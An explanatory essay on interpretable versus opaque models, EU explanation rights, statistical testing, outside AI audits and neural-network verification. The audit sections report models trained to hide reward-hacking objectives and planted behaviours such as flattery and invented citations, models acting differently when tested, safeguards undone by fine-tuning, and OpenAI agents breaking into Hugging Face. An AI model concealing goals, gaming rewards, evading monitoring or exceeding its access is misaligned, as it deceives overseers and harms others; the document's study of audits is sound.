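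In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a medical case in which a readable model may have saved lives. Researchers in the 1990s had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network did best. But a readable model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, and sending them home based on the model's predictions would have removed that protection. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same thing and nobody could check.

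Caruana's team later fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It predicted deaths about as well as the complex methods they compared it with, and doctors could see the curve for asthma and correct it.

Readable rules are harder to build for images, sound and ordinary text. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so even a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, and these were only a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. But layers that people can't read still decide which parts count as similar, and other researchers have found cases where the matched parts don't look alike to people. For general language tasks, nobody has a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large neural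 network.

### Choosing to be opaque

If readable models often do as well as opaque ones on loan or prison records, opacity there is largely a choice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* builds a legal argument on this. In economics, an agent acts on another's behalf and may be tempted to serve their own interests. The article treats organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. It argues that these organisations control how opaque their systems are because they choose the algorithm, so courts and regulators shouldn't accept a model's complexity as unavoidable.

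According to the article, the loss of performance from using a more explainable model "may often be small". It cites a 2022 study of public-policy data, which is good evidence for decisions about benefits or school places but little evidence about images. The article adds that accuracy on data like the training data isn't always the best measure of a good decision.

Organisations have another reason to avoid readable rules, which is that people might game them. A tax office that published its exact rule for choosing whom to audit would help people who cheat. According to the article, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four things are true:

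1. The rule relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the organisation really wants to know.
2. People can change the facts that the rule uses.
3. Changing them is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves a person's score without making them any more deserving.

Nobody can game a rule that depends on their age. Someone who pays off their debts after reading a lender's rule hasn't gamed it either, because they have become a better borrower. Where gaming is a danger, the organisation can show the full rule to an auditor and give the public less detail.

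The article also proposes a presumption in favour of more disclosure when error rates differ greatly between social groups, or when the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals is unusual. The organisation could try to rebut this presumption. Even the owner of an unreadable model could usually describe its training data.

### Readable versions of learned training rules

The choice between readable and unreadable rules also comes up for algorithms that train other systems. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to produce parts of a training method for agents that learn from rewards.

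They worked with four learned components. LPO penalises an agent for changing its behaviour too much at once. LPG, from Oh and colleagues (2020), replaces the usual equation for improving the agent. The other two, "No Features" and OPEN, calculate the correction to each weight. No Features uses only the weight, its slope and running averages of past slopes. OPEN also uses inputs such as how far training has gone and whether nearby neurons have stopped responding.

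Goldie and colleagues tried to produce these components in five ways:

- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network to do the job, by evolution or with meta-gradients.
- **Same-size distillation** trains a second network to imitate the first one's outputs.
- **Smaller distillation** does the same with layers half as wide.
- **Symbolic distillation** uses an evolutionary search to find a formula that imitates the network.
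- **Language-model proposal** gives OpenAI's o3-mini a hand-written algorithm to start from, reports how each version scores, and asks for a better one.

Most of the components learned from either a simulated four-legged robot or a set of simplified Atari games. The researchers then tested them on those tasks and on new ones. The two methods that produce readable results did well with few inputs and badly with many:

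| Component | Inputs | Formula imitating the network | Language model's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7 | About as good as the network | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | 8 | Struggled | Best on both |
| OPEN, no memory | About 20 | Failed badly | Failed badly |
| OPEN, with memory | About 20 | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | 19 | Not tried | Not tried |

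With OPEN's many inputs, the search for a formula tended to settle on one that was almost constant. In two cases the formula gave invalid numbers on new tasks. The researchers didn't attempt formulas for components with memory, because a formula that looked back over 20 steps of 19 inputs would need 380 variables. The language model couldn't make good use of OPEN's extra inputs even with a description of each, and many of its programs crashed.

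Its success on the version with memory is less impressive than it looks, because the best algorithm was very similar to Adam, its starting point, and later attempts to use more of the inputs made it much worse. For LPG, the researchers had no suitable algorithm to start from.

Copying a network into another of the same size took few resources and sometimes improved results on new tasks. Halving the copy's width was riskier, but both the same-size and half-width copies of LPG, which has about 200,000 parameters, did better on average than the original. Copying failed for OPEN with memory, whose calculations run through an agent's entire training.

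Goldie and colleagues rated black-box learning the best for scalability because only it could handle many inputs and long training runs. They called its results "almost completely uninterpretable". It was also slow and needed much practice in the simulated tasks. Formulas were only moderately readable because they often contained many unexplained constants. The search software could have favoured simpler formulas, but the researchers chose the closest imitations because these produced better agents. The language model's algorithms were the most readable, and they took little time or practice to find.

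The researchers judged readability subjectively and produced each component only once, so luck may have affected the ranking. The language model's algorithms also benefited from step sizes tuned separately for each task. o3-mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which might handle 20 inputs better. Finding a formula with hundreds of variables is more likely to remain difficult, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

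### Reading code and understanding it

The language model was rated highly partly because it explained each algorithm in plain words as it proposed it. But it wrote those explanations before anyone had run the code, so they could cover what the algorithm was supposed to do but not why it later worked. A fluent explanation may also be wrong, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers.

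Lion, a training method that researchers at Google published in 2023, shows how far apart reading and understanding can be. An evolutionary search found it after evaluating about 30,000 programs in a single run. It fits in a few lines. For each weight *w*, it blends the current slope with past slopes into a number *c*, then makes this change:

new *w* = *w* − step size × [sign of *c* + *λ* × *w*]

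Here *λ* is a hyperparameter, and the sign is 1 or −1, so Lion ignores how steep the slope is. Any engineer can follow the steps, but Lion didn't belong to any family of methods with an established theory, and its discoverers couldn't fully explain why it worked so well.

Later in 2023, Lizhang Chen and colleagues found part of the answer. They proved that Lion in effect minimises the objective while keeping every weight between −1/*λ* and 1/*λ*, a limit that isn't written anywhere in the code. For example, if *λ* is 0.1 and a weight has reached 10, then *λ* × *w* is 1. The strongest possible outward push is a sign of −1, which cancels it, so the weight stops growing. The same happens at −10.

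Experiments also suggest that showing people how a simple model works has mixed effects. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model weighted its inputs, and others saw only its prediction. Participants who saw the weights of a model with two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict. But seeing a model's weights made people worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, possibly because they had too much to look at.

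Doctors could spot the mistake about asthma because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They could see the pattern in the readable model, but they needed their own knowledge of hospitals to identify intensive care as the reason for it. A good reason to prefer a readable rule is that people with such knowledge can check it, though they still have to do so.

### The right to an explanation in European law

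EU data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what this phrase means.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the assessment company told her that certain data about her had been "given equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the decision. A second court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should provide. The expert's list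 included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the law requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. A national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

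The suggestion about different data is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it is more informative than a list of credits. The "both" and "average" rules each give two conditions equal credit, so an applicant who hears only that the conditions counted equally can't tell which rule the lender used. Telling the applicant what would happen if one condition failed would show which one it was. The ruling still leaves a difficulty for lenders that use large networks, because they can report how the output changes when they vary the inputs but may be unable to state the principles the network applies. The court did not require readable models, but a lender with one would find it much easier to comply.

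According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most kinds of system that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a note from the European leasing industry's association, confirms that these include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

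The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, although the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which will probably limit its practical effect, according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society.

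Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody can use it yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law passed in July, postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. While the law was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that Article 86 would have no practical effect during such a delay, because no system would yet count as high-risk.

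Even then, the Act will generally cover systems in use before that date only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A private lender that leaves an older credit model largely unchanged may therefore owe its customers an explanation only under the GDPR.

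## What can testing and outside audits establish?

People can test a decision rule even if they can't read it. For example, a bank can run its opaque loan network on thousands of old applications and count the mistakes. If there are none, the bank can do a short calculation to find out how strongly that result supports a low error rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. To find the largest rate they can't rule out, they solve

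(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16 per cent.

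Very strong safety claims are almost impossible to confirm by testing alone. Designers of passenger aircraft often aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that, they would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years. The count also starts again after any retraining, unless developers can show that the earlier results still apply.

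Near-duplicate tests don't count as independent trials. If a bank enters 100 applications 30 times each, changing only the applicant's name, it has run 3,000 tests but may have little more than 100 independent trials. Even if it finds no failures, that many trials can only support an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the failure rate.

The trials must also resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose Pomerleau's steering network had passed 3,000 tests on grassy roads, then driven a route where 2 per cent of the images showed a bridge. If it failed on every bridge, its failure rate would be at least 2 per cent, 20 times the 0.1 per cent limit the tests seemed to support. That limit would still be correct for grassy roads.

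### Conformal prediction

Someone who relies on a single prediction may want to know how far off it could be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, adds a margin of error to any model's predictions. Suppose a bank uses a network to estimate the value of houses:

1. The bank sets aside 99 houses with known sale prices that it didn't use in training.
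2. It runs the network on each house and records the size of the error.
3. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. It picks the 90th, which is, say, £18,000.
5. For every new house, it reports the network's estimate plus or minus £18,000.

This range has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true price if the new house comes from the same source as the other 99. The new house's error is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the error the bank picked. In general, for *n* test cases and a desired coverage of 1 − *α*, the bank picks error number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

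The method also works for yes-or-no questions. The error is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct answer. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7, the bank keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of repaying, only "will repay" remains. If it gives a 60 per cent chance, both answers remain, so the bank knows that the prediction is too uncertain to decide the case.

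The guarantee doesn't require knowledge of how the model works, and it holds even for a bad model, though its ranges will be wide. But it applies only to the average over all cases. If a tenth of the houses are rural, and the ranges contain the true price for 95 per cent of city houses but only 45 per cent of rural ones, the overall figure is still 90 per cent.

Distribution shift breaks this guarantee as well. Suppose the network's errors were spread evenly between £20,000 too low and £20,000 too high, so that 90 per cent of them fell within the margin of £18,000. If every house then loses £10,000 in value and the network's estimates stay the same, the errors will range from £10,000 too low to £30,000 too high, and only 70 per cent of the true prices will fall within the margin. The bank can recalculate the margin using recent sales, but the new one will also fail if the market moves again.

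### Would another model have decided differently?

A rejected loan applicant may care less about a model's average error than about whether an equally good model would have approved the loan. Auditors can investigate this by training many models that perform about equally well (a sample of the "Rashomon set") and comparing their decisions.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes reporting a conflict ratio for each person, meaning the share of models that reach the less common decision about them. If 35 of 50 models would approve an applicant and 15 would refuse, the ratio is 0.3. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Unlike ambiguity, the ratio shows how evenly the models split.

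To get a varied set of models, the auditor changes the random seed, the hyperparameters and the training data. Bootstrapping, a common way to vary the data, draws records at random from the original set and allows repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. In an experiment with artificial data, half the cases came from a region where the two labels were completely mixed, so good models should have split evenly on them. When the researchers trained 10,000 models on the same records, the models agreed too often in this region. As few as 200 models trained on bootstrapped records gave a much better estimate of the disagreement.

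The paper also compared this method with a program that can list every good small decision tree, a simple type of model. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the complete list contained more than 2 million trees, and for 52 per cent of people at least two of the trees disagreed. In a sample of 500 trees, the figure was 48 per cent. An auditor can therefore find most of the conflict with a fairly small sample, at least for trees, but a ratio of 0 doesn't prove that every good model would agree. The result also depends on the margin of accuracy allowed. In an experiment on employment data, the paper accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, so some of the conflict may have come from models that no careful organisation would use.

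The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems call for documentation of accuracy for "specific persons", and the paper argues that conflict ratios are one way to provide it. The Act also mentions groups of persons, so a company might be able to comply by reporting accuracy for each group. The paper advises organisations that use such systems to have a person review cases with high conflict, and accepts that this goes beyond what the Act requires.

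*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* tests how well a similar audit catches mistakes. Each model estimates the probability of one of two answers, and the audit gives the case a score:

score = distance of the average probability from ½ − average change in the models' predictions when the input changes slightly

If the average probability is 0.8 and small changes to the input move the predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. If they move the predictions by 0.2, the score is 0.1. The audit sends cases with scores below a threshold to a person.

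The researchers tried this with 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. About 40 per cent of wrong answers went unreviewed when the audit used a single model, compared with about 25 per cent with three models and about 15 per cent with all 100. Most of the improvement came from the first ten models. The audit required a lot of human work, because the threshold allowed it to send about a third of the cases for review. The calculation also assumed that the reviewers were always right.

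Some mistakes escaped because the models confidently agreed on the wrong answer, as the Catalan prison models sometimes did.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

Outsiders can't run either of these audits on a bank's network unless the bank lets them retrain it or gives them its training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what auditors can do with different kinds of access:

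| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any chosen inputs | Test sets and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, slopes and the ability to train the model further | Faster attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning |
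| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, design documents and the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods, and better-chosen tests |

When they wrote in January 2024, the known outside audits of leading AI models had mostly used black-box access.

One advantage of having a network's weights is speed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An auditor looking for a small change that makes the network fail wants to know how a small change to each number affects the output. With the weights, a computer can calculate all these effects in one backward pass through the network. An auditor who can only submit pictures might have to change one number at a time, which takes 150,529 queries, including one for the original picture, for a single step of the search. More efficient methods exist, but Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks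 are indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. The advantage is smaller for language models, because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo those refusals. An auditor who only asks the model questions may see only refusals. Missing these abilities matters most if the weights could leak or customers can fine-tune the model.

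Casper and colleagues also argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. This is consistent with the rule of three, which assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. They suggest that looking inside a model could provide a different kind of evidence. For example, asking a chatbot questions can reveal cases where it changes its answers to suit a user's politics, but can't show that there are none. If a classifier couldn't tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot didn't adjust its answers in this way. It wouldn't be proof, because another classifier might find what the first one missed.

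*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Black-box testing shows how the actual system behaves in practice, and it works for any kind of model. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since one describes the minimum an audit needs and the other describes what a thorough audit needs.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work in secure rooms on company premises or run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites.

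### Kroll's case against inscrutability

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll gives the most weight to outside-the-box access. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that people who call a system a black box focus too much on its mechanism. Someone decided that the system was fit for a purpose, and auditors can find out who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, how they measured success and what evidence convinced them. Auditors can also study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If outsiders can't get this information, Kroll blames the power of the organisation that controls the system. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

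A credit model might learn that people in expensive clothes tend to have higher incomes. An auditor can reject such a model without tracing its weights, because expensive clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and an applicant could borrow them.

Kroll's example of an audit based on outcomes is ProPublica's study of COMPAS. Without access to the secret method, its reporters found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. As Kroll notes, this difference follows mathematically from unequal arrest rates if a score is to mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk are arrested again, and 20 per cent of those rated low-risk:

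| | Rated high-risk | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Share of these wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 44 | 56 | 24 of 56, or 43% |
| Group B | 20 | 28 | 72 | 8 of 72, or 11% |

The audit showed that the tool's mistakes did affect the two groups differently. It couldn't determine whether the tool's scores should mean the same thing for both groups or whether both should have the same rate of wrongful ratings, which is a choice for people to make.

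Kroll's argument is stronger on responsibility than on prediction. GenProg had a clear purpose and readable tests, but its empty list still surprised its users. Kroll also writes that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism, which is too optimistic for large networks, given how often Anthropic's tracing method failed. He does accept that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, and that an audit may not reveal the whole mechanism. In his view, this gives organisations a reason to test such systems more carefully and to reject those they can't show to be fit for purpose.

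### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the scoring program rewarded chocolate.

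Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with greater access found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts and examining its features with sparse autoencoders. The result supports the case for greater access, but only one team was limited to queries, so the difference could also have come from skill or luck.

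Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test that AI agents can repeat many times. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each one in four versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in total. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess.

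An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right, and ran the agent 16 times for each model and set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three tools did much better:

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
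| Text completion | The model continues a piece of text outside the usual chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

In each case, a second model generated a wide variety of prompts. Without these prompts, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

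Tools for examining the models' internals were less successful overall, but sometimes they helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. With text completion, which used varied prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

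This is evidence that access to the weights does not always help. However, the three best tools require control over the exact text that the model receives, which ordinary chat services don't provide. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. For the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

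Real audits could be harder in some ways. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't show how often it would falsely flag a normal model. An auditor with ten guesses would also have to work out which one was right. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted through narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more gradually. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the stronger ones available in late 2026 might make better use of the same tools.

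Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours provably cannot be detected by any efficient test. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, which can distort the results, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges.

### Outside auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have gradually given outside auditors more access. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review a risk report by Anthropic. In early 2026, several companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

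In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike those inspectors, the METR employees have no legal authority over the company.

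Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the limits of the arrangement. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

Anthropic is creating three levels of access for auditors, and METR is the only auditor at the highest. Auditors at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio, one of these auditors, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Auditors at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though some material may be removed, and they can challenge the removals.

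OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors with different tasks:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
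- Transluce is spending six weeks on site to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is analysing models' internal activity during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't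 know what was left out.

Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. A record showing no attempts would be only as reliable as the monitoring used to produce it, because it would omit any attempt that went undetected. Apollo will therefore also examine whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

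Critics say that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

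More access also creates more material than people can read, and auditors may then rely on learned systems that they cannot fully check. This happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending a total of six days at the company. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

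Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It can evaluate a model without the company's invitation, either to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a query interface or other technical means. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

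These powers don't cover a lender's own credit-scoring network. National authorities will supervise such systems once the postponed rules for high-risk AI apply, and can then demand the training data as well as the documentation.

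## Can behaviour be bounded without being understood?

Auditors can test a system on only some of its possible inputs, however much access they have. In some cases, though, engineers can prove that a decision rule has a stated property for every input in a region, let a simpler component overrule the rule near a danger, or restrict how the rule's owner may change it later. None of these methods requires knowing how the rule reaches its decisions.

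### Bounds on a whole region of inputs

Formal verification starts from an exact statement of what a network must do. Write *f* for the network, *X* for the set of inputs in question and *ψ* for the condition that the output has to meet. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out the problem, a program called a verifier has to decide whether

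*ψ*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*

For a lender, *X* could be every possible applicant with no income, and *ψ* could be "the output is a refusal". The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, the developers can study it. If it shows that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in *X*. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the network is fixed and always stops, but the number of possible inputs makes it difficult.

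Verifiers therefore calculate limits for the whole region at once. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example where this goes wrong. There are two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and the first layer calculates

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂
*y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

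Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval bounds put the total between −4 and 4. But *y*₁ + *y*₂ is 2*x*₁, so the true range is −2 to 2. The total could reach 4 only if *x*₂ were 1 in the first formula and −1 in the second. Interval bounds are computed as if *y*₁ and *y*₂ were unrelated, and errors like this grow from layer to layer.

Linear bounds avoid the problem by writing each limit as a formula in the original inputs. The best-known version is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It works backwards from the output to the inputs, so *x*₂ cancels and the total is bounded between −2 and 2. If the designers need the total to stay below 3, they can prove that it does with linear bounds but not with interval bounds.

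Activation functions make this harder because their graphs bend. CROWN encloses each graph between two straight lines, one never below it and the other never above it. A very small network shows what this approximation loses. It has a single input *x* between −1 and 1, and two neurons with the ReLU function, which turns negative totals into 0. The first neuron receives *x* and the second receives 2*x* − 1. The output, which is the first neuron's value minus the second's, is 0 for negative *x*, rises to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at *x* = 1.

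Suppose the designers want a proof that the output never exceeds 0.6. The first neuron's value is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and the second's is never below the line (2*x* − 1)/4. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an upper limit of 0.75 on the output for every *x*, which is too high to prove the property. Other slopes for the second line give an even higher limit.

The remedy is branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into cases and calculates new limits for each. Here it can split on whether the first neuron is switched on:

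| Method | Highest output it allows | Proves the limit of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 | No |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | No |
| Linear bounds, *x* below 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, *x* at 0 or above | 0.5 | Yes |

For negative *x*, both neurons output 0. Otherwise the first outputs *x* and the second outputs at least *x* − 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5. These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Bounds alone can be inconclusive. Branch-and-bound eventually gets an answer, but each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

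### Collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested an early verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had trained the networks to reproduce a table of the right advice for each situation, because the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the computers on many aircraft. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, takes in the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) to a strong left or right turn.

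With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, avoided most of them by splitting on a neuron only when it had failed to settle the matter in other ways. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the limits often fixed all the rest. The results for five of the ten properties were mixed:

| Property | Networks proved | Counterexample found | Ran out of time |
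|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| If the height difference is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
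| If the height difference is large and the last advice was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row took nearly 110 hours of computing. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, a disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be harmless, and the mistake was in the property that people had written. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may rate "clear of conflict" last if the aircraft was already turning.

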